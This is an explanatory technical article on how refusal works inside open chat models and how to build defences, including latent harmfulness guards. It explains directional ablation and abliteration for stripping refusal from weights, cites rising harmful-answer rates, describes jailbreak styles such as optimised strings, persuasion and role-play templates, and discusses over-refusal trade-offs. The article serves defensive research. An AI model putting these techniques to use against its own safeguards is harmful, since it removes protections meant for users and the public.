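# Defences built on separate harmfulness signals and multi-directional refusal in language models

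## Refusal as a direction inside the model, and what an attacker can change

A chat model is a large language model that its developer has trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Part of this training, called safety training, teaches the model to refuse requests, such as those for help with fraud or a weapon, by apologising instead of answering. Refusal is a safeguard inside the model, whereas other protections a provider may add, such as filters on incoming text or limits on use, are outside it.

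Since 2024, researchers have had a fairly concrete understanding of how refusal works inside openly available models, but the measurements that explain refusal can also be used to switch it off. Developers have used this understanding to build two broad kinds of defence. Some read the model's internal signals to decide whether a request is harmful. Others retrain the model to keep refusing after someone has removed the signal that normally triggers refusal. Building or judging either kind requires knowing where these signals are and which of them a given attacker can reach.

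### The residual stream and its directions

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and writes its result by adding it back in. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so at any depth the stream is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

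It also matters which token's vector is read. Attention, one of the two kinds of component in a layer, moves information from one token's residual stream to another's, so the vector at the end of a prompt can carry a good deal of information about the text before it. In a chat model, a template wraps the user's instruction in markers, which leaves a few fixed tokens between the instruction and the answer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call these the post-instruction tokens. They looked for refusal there because the model is about to start its response at that point.

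A direction is a vector used to indicate which way to point in the model's activation space. The dot product measures how far an activation (the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position) lies along a direction, and is computed by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Many researchers suppose that the concepts a model represents correspond to such directions. A simple way to find one is the difference in means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and average the activations at a chosen layer and position, then do the same for harmless prompts and subtract the second average from the first.

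In an example with two-entry vectors, if the harmful prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones average (1, 2), the difference is (4, 0). The second entry, which might encode the prompt's language or length, cancels out. Dividing the difference by its length, 4, gives (1, 0), a unit vector in the same direction.

### Removing the direction, and adding it

Arditi and colleagues applied this method to 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed many candidate directions and chose as the refusal direction the one that best controlled refusal while changing the model's other behaviour least. They then intervened on this direction in two opposite ways.

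The intervention that removes it is directional ablation. For an activation h and a direction r of unit length, the new activation is

h' = h − r(r·h)

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of h that points along r, and the formula subtracts this part. With h = (5, 2) and r = (1, 0), the dot product is 5, the part to subtract is (5, 0), and the result is (0, 2). The formula works only if r has unit length. With r = (2, 0), it subtracts too much and gives (−15, 2). The direction doesn't have to line up with a single entry. With r = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (5, 2) becomes (2.24, −1.68), whose dot product with r is zero. Arditi and colleagues subtracted this part at every layer and every token position, so that the direction never reappeared in the stream.

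In the toy example, the average harmless activation, (1, 2), also becomes (0, 2), so a later layer that relied on r can no longer tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Ablation leaves anything at right angles to r unchanged, which is why an ablated model can still write, calculate and answer questions. A defence can use this, because refusal that depends on one of these other directions is also left intact.

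Without intervention, the 13 models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. When the direction was ablated, they refused less often and produced unsafe answers. Arditi and colleagues then added the difference vector to the activations while the models processed 100 harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. In these models, a single direction was therefore both necessary and sufficient for refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) included the same two interventions as a control in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and again removing the direction lowered the refusal rate and adding it raised the rate.

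It is less clear what the direction represents. The method contrasts harmful prompts with harmless ones, and a safety-trained model refuses the harmful ones, so the average difference mixes the harm in the request with the model's readiness to refuse it. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged this, noting that their direction might stand for "harm" or "danger". They also described their work as an existence proof and did not claim to have found the best way to extract the direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) later found evidence of two distinct signals at two token positions.

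### Why safety training looks cheap to remove

Before this result, the familiar way to undo safety training was fine-tuning, which trains the model further on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Ablation needs only the requests, without harmful answers or a training run. An attacker can make it permanent by editing the weights (the model's learned parameters) in a way that is mathematically equivalent to the subtraction above. Practitioners call this edit abliteration. Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs less than $5 of computing for a 70-billion-parameter model.

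The edited models also keep most of their ability. After the edit, Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9, and 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, down from 91.2. Only TruthfulQA scores fell consistently, with the same model dropping from 61.8 to 59.5. That test covers misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the subjects that models refuse, so a change there is less surprising.

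Together, these results suggest that safety training leaves the model's harmful knowledge in place and adds a small signal that controls access to it. An attacker may need much less effort to remove that signal than the developer needed to add it.

The removal was more complete in some cases than in others. Arditi and colleagues ran the edited models on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard test. The share of requests that got a harmful answer from Qwen 7B rose from 7.0% to 79.2%. For Llama-2 70B, it reached only 4.4% with the default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation, but 62.9% without it. Anyone who holds the weights also chooses the system prompt, so the 62.9% figure is the relevant one for an open release.

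Arditi and colleagues argued that their ablation method did not substantially change the risk of releasing weights, because fine-tuning could already remove refusal. That is a fair assessment of the risk, but ablation and fine-tuning are separate problems for the designer of a defence, since a model that resists ablation may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning.

### Three levels of access

Whether a defence can work at all depends first on what the attacker is able to change.

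| Level of access | What the attacker can change | Defences that can work |
|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts | The text of the request | Guards, monitoring and account limits on the host's side; trained-in refusal |
| Fine-tuning through a hosted service | The text of the request and the training data | All of the above, plus data screening, safer training procedures and tests of the tuned model |
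| Holding the weights | The weights, the activations and all the surrounding software | Trained-in refusal; gaps that the developer left in the model's knowledge |

An attacker who can only send prompts cannot perform directional ablation, which requires access to the model's activations, but prompts can still influence the same signal. In one small model, Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that appending an optimised string of text to a harmful request reduced activation along the refusal direction to roughly the level of a harmless request. They tested one string on one model, so the result only illustrates how such attacks may work.

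*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed defence against abliteration, lists the host's responses at this level as input filters, rate limits, monitoring and the power to withdraw access. The host can also run a guard, a classifier that checks requests or answers and blocks the harmful ones. A guard may judge the text alone or draw on the model's activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a guard in production that uses activations. Its first stage is a linear probe, a classifier that scores an activation by a weighted sum of its entries. A latent guard, which judges a request from the model's internal harmfulness signal, also needs a host to run it.

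An attacker can change more through hosted fine-tuning, where a customer uploads a dataset and the provider trains a version of the model on it and serves the result over its own interface. The customer has no direct access to the weights. In the threat model of *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the attacker controls only the data and cannot alter the architecture, the loss function or the optimisation. Threat models differ in how much of the data may be harmful. *Surgery* (2026) assumes a mixture of harmful and ordinary examples that nobody can separate. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), which concerns models that write code, allows for an entirely harmful dataset.

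According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), screening uploads catches openly harmful data, but some attacks get past content moderation with a very small proportion of harmful examples. Controlling the training itself is a better defence, because the provider can add its own safety objectives to the customer's data. The provider can then test the tuned model before serving it and keep a guard running in front of it afterwards.

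OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform have been unable to start since May 7, 2026, and active existing customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so they will still need guarding after new fine-tuning ends.

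A guard is separate from the model, so an attacker who has the weights can run the model without it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that users of open-weight models can trivially disable content filters and other external safeguards. OpenAI's *gpt oss model card*, published with the company's own open-weight models, acknowledges that OpenAI can neither add further mitigations nor revoke access after release. It adds that some businesses deploying the models will have to rebuild for themselves the protections that OpenAI's hosted products include. A guard is still worth having for a deployer who wants to use one.

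Trained-in refusal remains in the weights when a model is released. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. This is slightly too strong by their own account, because they also rate filtering hazardous material out of the original training data among the most durable defences, since nobody can reactivate a capability that the model never learned. But filtering has to happen before the model is trained. A developer who already has a trained model must make its refusal harder to remove, and attempts to do this have a poor record. The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its second key update, found that attackers could fine-tune open models on fewer than 100 examples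 to reverse existing techniques for making them resistant to misuse.

In the threat model of Brugere and colleagues, an attacker at this level has unlimited computing power, chooses where and how strongly to ablate, and can keep trying until something works. The defender acts only once, before release, and never sees the attacker's prompts. A single fixed attack is therefore a much weaker test of a defence than the attacks it will face after release.

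### Attack success rate and over-refusal

The usual measure in such tests is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under a given attack. The HarmBench percentages above are attack success rates. As the Llama-2 figures show, the rate means little without the test conditions, and the method of judging answers matters as much as the attack. Early work often counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". This method doesn't check whether the rest of the answer is harmful or even coherent, so Arditi and colleagues also had a second model classify each answer as safe or unsafe.

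Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A defence can drive the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, but over-refusal then reaches 100%. Less extreme versions of this trade-off are common. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal and strengthened each in turn. With every direction, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until both were close to their maximum, so reporting only the harmful requests would have made the change look like a safety gain.

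It is good practice to publish attack results and over-refusal rates for the same system, and preferably to measure over-refusal on real use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's account of an earlier host-run guard, reports both. The guard raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations from the company's chat service.

Even this pair of numbers can make a defence that works by damaging the model look better than it is. Brugere and colleagues point out that a harm classifier will mark gibberish, evasion and off-topic replies as safe. A model that produces nonsense after an attack therefore gets the same low attack success rate as one that understood the request and declined it. So they score coherence, directness and general capability as well as harm and over-refusal.

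## Measuring harmfulness and refusal separately, and counting refusal's directions

The usual refusal direction mixes how harmful a request is with how ready the model is to refuse it. Separating the two requires harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues designed their experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* around such prompts, using three open chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B). Most of their steps can also be used to measure harmfulness and refusal in other models.

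### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues read the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which is the template token just before the answer. Arditi and colleagues had looked for refusal only among the template tokens.

Both positions come after the full request, so attention can carry any information in the request to either one. The later position can also draw on the template tokens, but these are the same for every request, so they add no information about its content. If the two positions hold different signals, the difference must come from computation the model does between them.

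To test whether the template tokens affect refusal, Zhao and colleagues removed them, so that the input ended with the instruction, and gave the models harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. Refusals fell from 100% to 85.3% on Llama-2, from 96% to 58.9% on Llama-3 and from 98% to 81.3% on Qwen2. The template tokens therefore contribute to refusal, though all three models still refused most requests without them. Part of the fall may be due to the unfamiliar format, which can weaken a model's behaviour in general. Chat models are rarely trained on instructions without the closing marker. The sample outputs do show real compliance, such as a fake news article about a political candidate.

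### Where misjudged prompts fall

The next step compares activations with two reference points. At each layer and position, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused, and separately those of harmless prompts that it answered. They then scored any other activation h by which average it resembled more:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

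The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. With averages of (4, 1) and (1, 4), an activation of (3, 1) has cosines of about 1.00 and 0.54. Its score is the difference, 0.46, so it belongs with the harmful group.

Misjudged prompts can show whether the grouping depends on harm or refusal, which go together in both reference groups. At the last instruction token, harmful requests that the model had answered fell mainly with the harmful group, and harmless requests that it had refused fell mainly with the harmless group. At the final template token the pattern reversed, and prompts grouped by whether the model refused them. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers in Llama-2. Zhao and colleagues also tested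 the neighbouring tokens and found that both kinds of misjudged prompt grouped by harm in all three models only at the last instruction token.

The choice of prompts weakens this result a little. The models refused nearly everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues had to add SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of unsafe request, to find enough harmful prompts that the models would answer. They searched for these prompts separately at each position, so the two halves of the reversal don't use exactly the same prompts. The search was easier at the earlier position because the models refuse less when the input ends there. The refused harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of harmless questions built around alarming words such as "kill" and "strangle", and other kinds of over-refusal may behave differently.

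### Two directions and the reply inversion task

Zhao and colleagues computed two difference-in-means directions from the same activations. The harmfulness direction is the average activation for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones, taken at the last instruction token. The refusal direction is the average for refused instructions minus the average for accepted ones, taken at the final template token. On Llama-2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the activations of new prompts was 0.57 for prompts the model refused and −0.14 for prompts it accepted.

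A cosine of 0.1 is still larger than expected by chance. Llama-2-7B's residual stream has 4,096 entries, so two random directions in it typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. But the overlap is small. Projecting the refusal direction out of the harmfulness direction would remove only 1% of the harmfulness direction's squared length, since 0.1 squared is 0.01.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations of harmless requests can make a model refuse them. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced 94% refusals at its best layer, and the refusal direction produced 100%. We can't tell from the refusal rate whether the two directions work in the same way, because making a model represent a request as more harmful and pushing it directly to refuse both lead to refusal.

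The reply inversion task separates these cases by changing what a refusal word means. After the user's request, Zhao and colleagues added a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and told the model to reply "Certainly" if the answer was yes and "No" otherwise. Strengthening the model's harmfulness signal should now make "Certainly" more likely, while pushing the model towards refusal should make "No" more likely. The results on Qwen2 were broadly as follows.

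| Request | Usual reply | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it moves the reply to "Certainly" | Adding it leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it moves the reply to "No" | Subtracting it leaves "Certainly" |

Llama-3 behaved similarly, and so did Qwen2 with other wordings of the question. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of a request, whereas the refusal direction mainly carries surface signals of refusal.

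The evidence is stronger for the harmfulness direction. It produced "Certainly" on harmless requests, which a plain push towards refusal would not do. The refusal direction left the reply unchanged. It may have no effect on the model's judgement of harm, or it may raise that judgement but also favour the word "No", which would hide the increase.

Zhao and colleagues also applied the two interventions to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every input token because adding it to the instruction tokens alone had almost no effect. A further experiment avoided this difference by taking harmful-minus-harmless directions from several token positions and applying each to the tokens before the question. On Qwen2 and Llama-3, the direction from the last instruction token changed the reply most often.

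### Does the position or the concept make the difference?

The harmfulness and refusal directions come from different token positions, so their low cosine similarity could also arise because the model represents the same concept in different directions at different tokens. Checking this requires two contrasts at a single position.

Joad and colleagues made such a comparison on Gemma-2-9B, at a template token just before the answer. They computed one direction from the usual contrast, between refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones, and another from refused and answered harmless prompts, so that only refusal differed. The cosine between the two directions was again about 0.1. Noise doesn't explain this low cosine, because each direction stayed much the same when recomputed from other prompts, with cosines of 0.92 and 0.77. Directions can therefore differ this much even when measured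 at the same token position.

The same comparison casts doubt on the claim that the end of the prompt encodes refusal and little else. If it did, both contrasts should have given nearly the same direction, since both compare refused prompts with answered ones. When Joad and colleagues held harm fixed the other way, by comparing refused harmful prompts with answered harmful ones, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the usual one. So the usual refusal direction probably still contains some information about harm, and mistaken refusals of harmless requests seem to depend partly on something else. The two positions differ in which concept they encode more strongly, but neither encodes only one.

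Differences between kinds of harm also support measuring harmfulness and refusal separately. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions for each risk category in CatQA, a labelled set of harmful questions. On Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. They then tried to reverse the model's judgement of requests in that category by subtracting harmfulness directions. The model answered "No" every time with the category's own direction or the one for adult content, but the figures were only 32% for the political campaigning direction and 52% for the average across categories. A classifier that relies on one average harmfulness direction may therefore miss categories that its examples don't cover.

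According to Joad and colleagues, two other groups have found a similar split. Zhang and Sun (2026) separated a direction for detecting harm from one for carrying out a refusal, and Yeo and colleagues (2025) found separate sets of features for harm and refusal.

It is uncertain how far this extends to current models. Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 date from 2023 and 2024, and the versions tested have at most 8 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof, and acknowledge that the two signals may be interleaved or may look different in larger models. The link between the signals also varied among the three models. On Llama-2 and Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues suggest that harmfulness may sometimes not be enough to trigger refusal. A clear harmfulness signal therefore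 doesn't guarantee refusal, and a developer has to measure both in the model at hand.

### Three meanings of "multi-dimensional"

Separating harmfulness from refusal leaves open how many directions refusal has. Researchers disagree about this, partly because they count different things. "Multi-dimensional" can mean that activations vary along many directions, that several directions can each control refusal independently, or that different directions affect the model's behaviour differently.

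Variation is the easiest to measure. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) starts from a contrast matrix, in which each row is a harmful prompt's activation minus that of its paired harmless prompt. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the rows' length as possible, in descending order. The square of each direction's singular value is the sum of the squared dot products of the rows with that direction.

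The stable rank turns the singular values into one number:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²

A matrix with singular values of 10, 3 and 1 has a stable rank of (100 + 9 + 1) / 100 = 1.1. With singular values of 10, 8 and 6, the stable rank is (100 + 64 + 36) / 100 = 2.0. Both matrices have an ordinary rank of 3, which counts every non-zero singular value, however small. The first matrix has a lower stable rank because nearly all of its signal lies along one direction, while the second matrix's signal is spread more widely. The stable rank is at least 1, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all non-zero singular values are equal.

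The result depends on whether the analyst first subtracts the average row. Suppose a matrix has two rows, (10, 1) and (10, −1). Its singular values are about 14.1 and 1.4, so the stable rank is 1.01, and the main direction is the first entry. Subtracting the average row, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The stable rank is then 1, but the main direction is the second entry, because the subtraction has removed the large difference between harmful and harmless prompts that the rows shared. Principal component analysis, a common alternative to the plain decomposition, subtracts the average. This may be why it was the only one of three methods that did not give Wang and colleagues effective control of refusal on Llama-3.1-8B.

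A stable rank also depends on the prompts. Prompts that vary more in topic and length will spread the activations along more directions, whether or not the model uses those directions to decide anything. The measure works best for comparing one model before and after a change in training, such as latent adversarial training, with the same prompts and treatment of the average. It can't show how many directions an attacker would have to remove.

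### The case for several independent directions

Finding directions that control refusal requires intervening on them. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for such directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They looked for vectors that met two conditions. Adding more of the vector should make refusal steadily more likely, and ablating it should make the model answer harmful prompts without changing its replies to harmless ones.

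Wollschläger and colleagues found regions of such vectors, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every weighted sum of a set of perpendicular vectors in which no weight is negative. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where both entries are zero or positive. It includes (0.6, 0.8) but excludes (0.6, −0.8), whose negative weight could work against refusal. To test a cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one separately.

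Every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones of up to five dimensions that controlled refusal. As the cones gained dimensions, more of the directions sampled from them had little effect, and this decline in quality was faster in small models. On Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily independent. Ablating one doesn't change the activation's dot product with the other at that point in the model, but later layers compute from the altered activation. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating either of two perpendicular refusal directions weakened the other in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

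Several directions came close to this condition and still affected refusal more than random vectors did, although each new one had less effect than the last. The best evidence that they involve different mechanisms comes from removing them together. On Gemma 2 2B, the attack success rate rose with each additional direction removed, and with four or more removed it exceeded the rate from removing the ordinary difference-in-means direction. Removing difference-in-means directions from several layers together brought no such gain.

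This evidence needs some caution because the search trained every direction towards the same target answers, which Wollschläger and colleagues had produced by intervening on the ordinary refusal direction. They were therefore searching for other ways to reproduce one known effect, and they acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are. An optimiser may also find a direction that stops refusal when intervened on but that the model otherwise uses little. They partly answered this second concern by showing that changes to the prompt text alone could suppress one of the independent directions.

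### The case for one effective dimension

Joad and colleagues studied 11 refusal categories, including requests that are unsafe, incomplete, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as though it were a person. Most pairs of the categories' directions had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions are geometrically distinct. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused.

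The model's stated reason for refusing changed with the direction. On Gemma-2-9B, the direction for requests that treat the model as human led it to cite its own limitations in all 25 test cases, while the direction for general safety requests always led it to cite safety. The effect was weaker in other models, with Llama-3 and Qwen mostly citing safety even under the first direction. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found a similar pattern with two directions, one for questions outside the model's knowledge and one for unsafe requests. Both generally increased refusal, by amounts that varied between model families, and each tended to produce the matching explanation.

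Joad and colleagues attribute the common effect to a shared core of features. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation with a small number of active features, and ranked the features by how much more often they were active for refused harmful prompts than for answered harmless ones. At one layer of Gemma, 893 of the top 1,000 features were the same in all 11 categories. Some of this overlap comes from the study's design, since ten of the categories shared a pool of harmless prompts.

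Ablating the directions gave less uniform results than adding them. Joad and colleagues removed each direction in turn and counted how many prompts the model stopped refusing, using one pool of prompts from all the categories.

| Model | Direction from a single category | One direction from a mixture of all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.9–73.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.1–39.1% | 69.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0–14.1% | 81.1% |

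A single direction was therefore enough to remove most refusals, provided it came from a broad set of prompts. However, the figures are hard to reconcile with the study's main discussion, where Joad and colleagues report that ablating the safety direction made refusals of unsafe requests collapse. In this pool, ablating it reversed only 1.8% of refusals on Gemma.

Wang and colleagues define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress it, beyond which more directions bring little improvement. They count an intervention as successful only if the answer changes as intended and remains coherent. They tested one, two, three and five directions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

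In both models, one direction was enough to suppress the refusals of harmful requests that come from safety training, even when the prompt also instructed the model to decline such requests. Several directions worked about equally well, which agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues, who also found multiple directions.

But even five directions didn't reliably control refusal when a prompt told the model to refuse everything, including a harmless question about nuclear physics. Ablation had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B and made Qwen2.5-3B's answers incoherent. Directions from safety refusals also did little to suppress these instructed refusals. However, Wang and colleagues took the safety directions at the end of the prompt and the others at the end of a finished answer, so this comparison also changes both position and concept. They tested only two models, neither large.

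Refusal may involve more directions in larger or newer models. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in small Qwen models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more. The larger models in that comparison, unlike Llama-3.1-8B, write out their reasoning before they answer, so size may not be the cause. Winninger also found that most of the additional directions barely induced refusal when added. Winninger considers the measurement of refusal the study's main weakness, because changing a judge model's instructions can change the score.

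### What the count means for a defender

The evidence for several directions is compatible with the evidence for one effective dimension, because many directions can exist while disabling any one of them is enough to stop refusal. The directions would then work like switches wired in series, where opening any one turns the lamp off and each extra switch adds another way to do so. Extra directions would make refusal harder to stop only if they worked like switches wired in parallel, where the lamp stays on until every switch is open.

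A concept cone in an ordinary model resembles the series circuit, because ablating a single direction from it can suppress refusal. Its five dimensions don't protect the model, and they mean that training it to withstand the loss of one direction may leave it exposed to the loss of another. A defender should therefore search for refusal directions again after training, using a broad mixture of prompts. On the undefended Qwen-7B, a badly chosen direction reversed 0.9% of refusals and a well-chosen one reversed 87.1%, so testing with the wrong direction could make an undefended model look robust.

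Refusal directions that an attacker has to remove together are closer to the parallel circuit. The combined ablations on Gemma 2 2B and the results on larger Qwen models suggest that some such redundancy may already exist, and a developer could try to train more of it into a model. The developer can measure it by removing one direction, then two, then three, and recording harmful answers, coherence and general ability at each step. A rise in stable rank without any improvement in this test would mean only that the activations had spread out. Giving different reasons for refusing doesn't protect a model either if one intervention still stops all of the refusals.

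For a guard that reads harmfulness, the number of refusal directions matters less than whether the harmfulness signal still works after someone removes them. The cosine of 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions on Llama-2 is encouraging, because subtracting the refusal direction would directly remove very little of the harmfulness direction. But Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction can weaken another in later layers even when the two are perpendicular. The designer of a guard therefore needs to ablate refusal in the model and measure how well the harmfulness signal still separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

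## Building a latent guard from the model's own harmfulness signal

A latent guard uses the model's harmfulness signal to decide whether each request is harmful. It adds only a small calculation on activations the model already computes when it processes the request, and it can finish before the model writes its first word.

### The procedure

Zhao and colleagues built their guard from 200 prompts, without a training run:

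1. Collect 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream at the last token of the instruction, at every layer.
3. At each layer, average the harmful activations to get a harmful centre and the harmless activations to get a harmless centre.
4. For a new request, compute the cosine similarity between its activation and the harmful centre at each layer, and subtract its cosine similarity to the harmless centre.
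5. Average these differences over all layers.
6. Classify the request as harmful if the average is above a threshold, which is zero by default.

Suppose a model has three layers and a new request gives the following values.

| Layer | Similarity to harmful centre | Similarity to harmless centre | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.71 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.18 |

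The differences add up to 0.23, so their average is about 0.08. Because the average is above zero, the guard classifies the request as harmful, even though the second layer's difference was slightly negative. On Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, the guard computes 64 cosines per request, which is negligible next to the computation needed to run the model.

The guard's accuracy depends on the prompts used to compute the centres. Zhao and colleagues took most of the harmful prompts from AdvBench and JailbreakBench. The guard classified better when they added harmful requests that the model had answered, along with some refused ones from SORRY-Bench, probably because a centre built only from refused prompts of one style partly reflects refusal and style. The centres are also specific to one model, so a developer should recompute them after retraining it. However, the scores of harmful requests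 barely changed in the one narrow fine-tuning attack that Zhao and colleagues tried.

### The comparison with Llama Guard 3

Zhao and colleagues compared their guard with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate language model that Meta trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. They tested both on prompts that the chat model had mishandled. Three of the test sets contain jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten to get past refusal. Some add an optimised string, some argue that the model ought to help, and some place the request inside a role-play template. One of the other two sets contains plain harmful requests that the model answered, and the other contains harmless requests that it refused. The table gives the percentage that each guard classified correctly, with the latent guard first and Llama Guard 3 second.

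| Test set | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 / 0.0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Templates | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful requests answered | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

The latent guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Its largest loss was on Qwen2, where it caught 53.5% of the template jailbreaks and Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. Its largest gains were on persuasion, but it still missed between a quarter and more than half of those prompts. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasion sometimes changes the model's internal judgement, which turns the harmfulness score negative. A latent guard can't detect harm in these cases because it relies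 on the model representing the prompt as harmful. The other two kinds of jailbreak mostly suppressed the refusal signal and often left the harmfulness signal high.

The first four rows contain only harmful prompts, so their "accuracy" is a detection rate. Only the last row shows false alarms, which are harmless requests that the guard flags. On the harmless prompts that each model had refused, the latent guard's false-alarm rate was 0% on Llama-2, 21.5% on Llama-3 and 8.4% on Qwen2. These prompts are unusually hard to classify because they contain alarming words, and the table doesn't show how often the guard would flag ordinary requests.

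A further test on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, gives a less favourable picture.

| Guard | Unsafe messages flagged | Safe messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.2% | 7.4% |
| Latent guard on Qwen2 | 34.0% | 19.9% |
| Latent guard on Llama-3 | 31.7% | 16.5% |
| Latent guard on Llama-2 | 72.7% | 64.7% |

The Llama-2 guard, which looked the strongest in the first comparison, flagged almost two-thirds of the safe messages, so its high detection rate here is weak evidence that it can tell harmful messages from safe ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute the weaker results to differences between their reference prompts and the new data, and note that Llama Guard 3 was trained on a much larger and broader dataset. Both explanations are reasonable, but a deployed guard will also receive requests unlike its reference prompts.

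### Setting the threshold

A threshold of zero may produce too many false alarms, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the best value because the two groups overlap.

A developer can instead choose the false-alarm rate and derive the threshold from it. Suppose they collect 100,000 harmless requests from ordinary use and are willing to flag 0.1% of them. They score every request and set the threshold at the 101st highest score, so that 100 requests score above it. They then apply that threshold to harmful prompts to find the detection rate. If the new threshold were 0.10, the request in the worked example would get through, because it scored 0.08.

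A guard needs a very low false-alarm rate because harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic. If 100 in every million requests are harmful, a guard with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate catches 90 of them and flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% reduces the mistaken flags to about 1,000, but the guard will usually catch fewer harmful requests.

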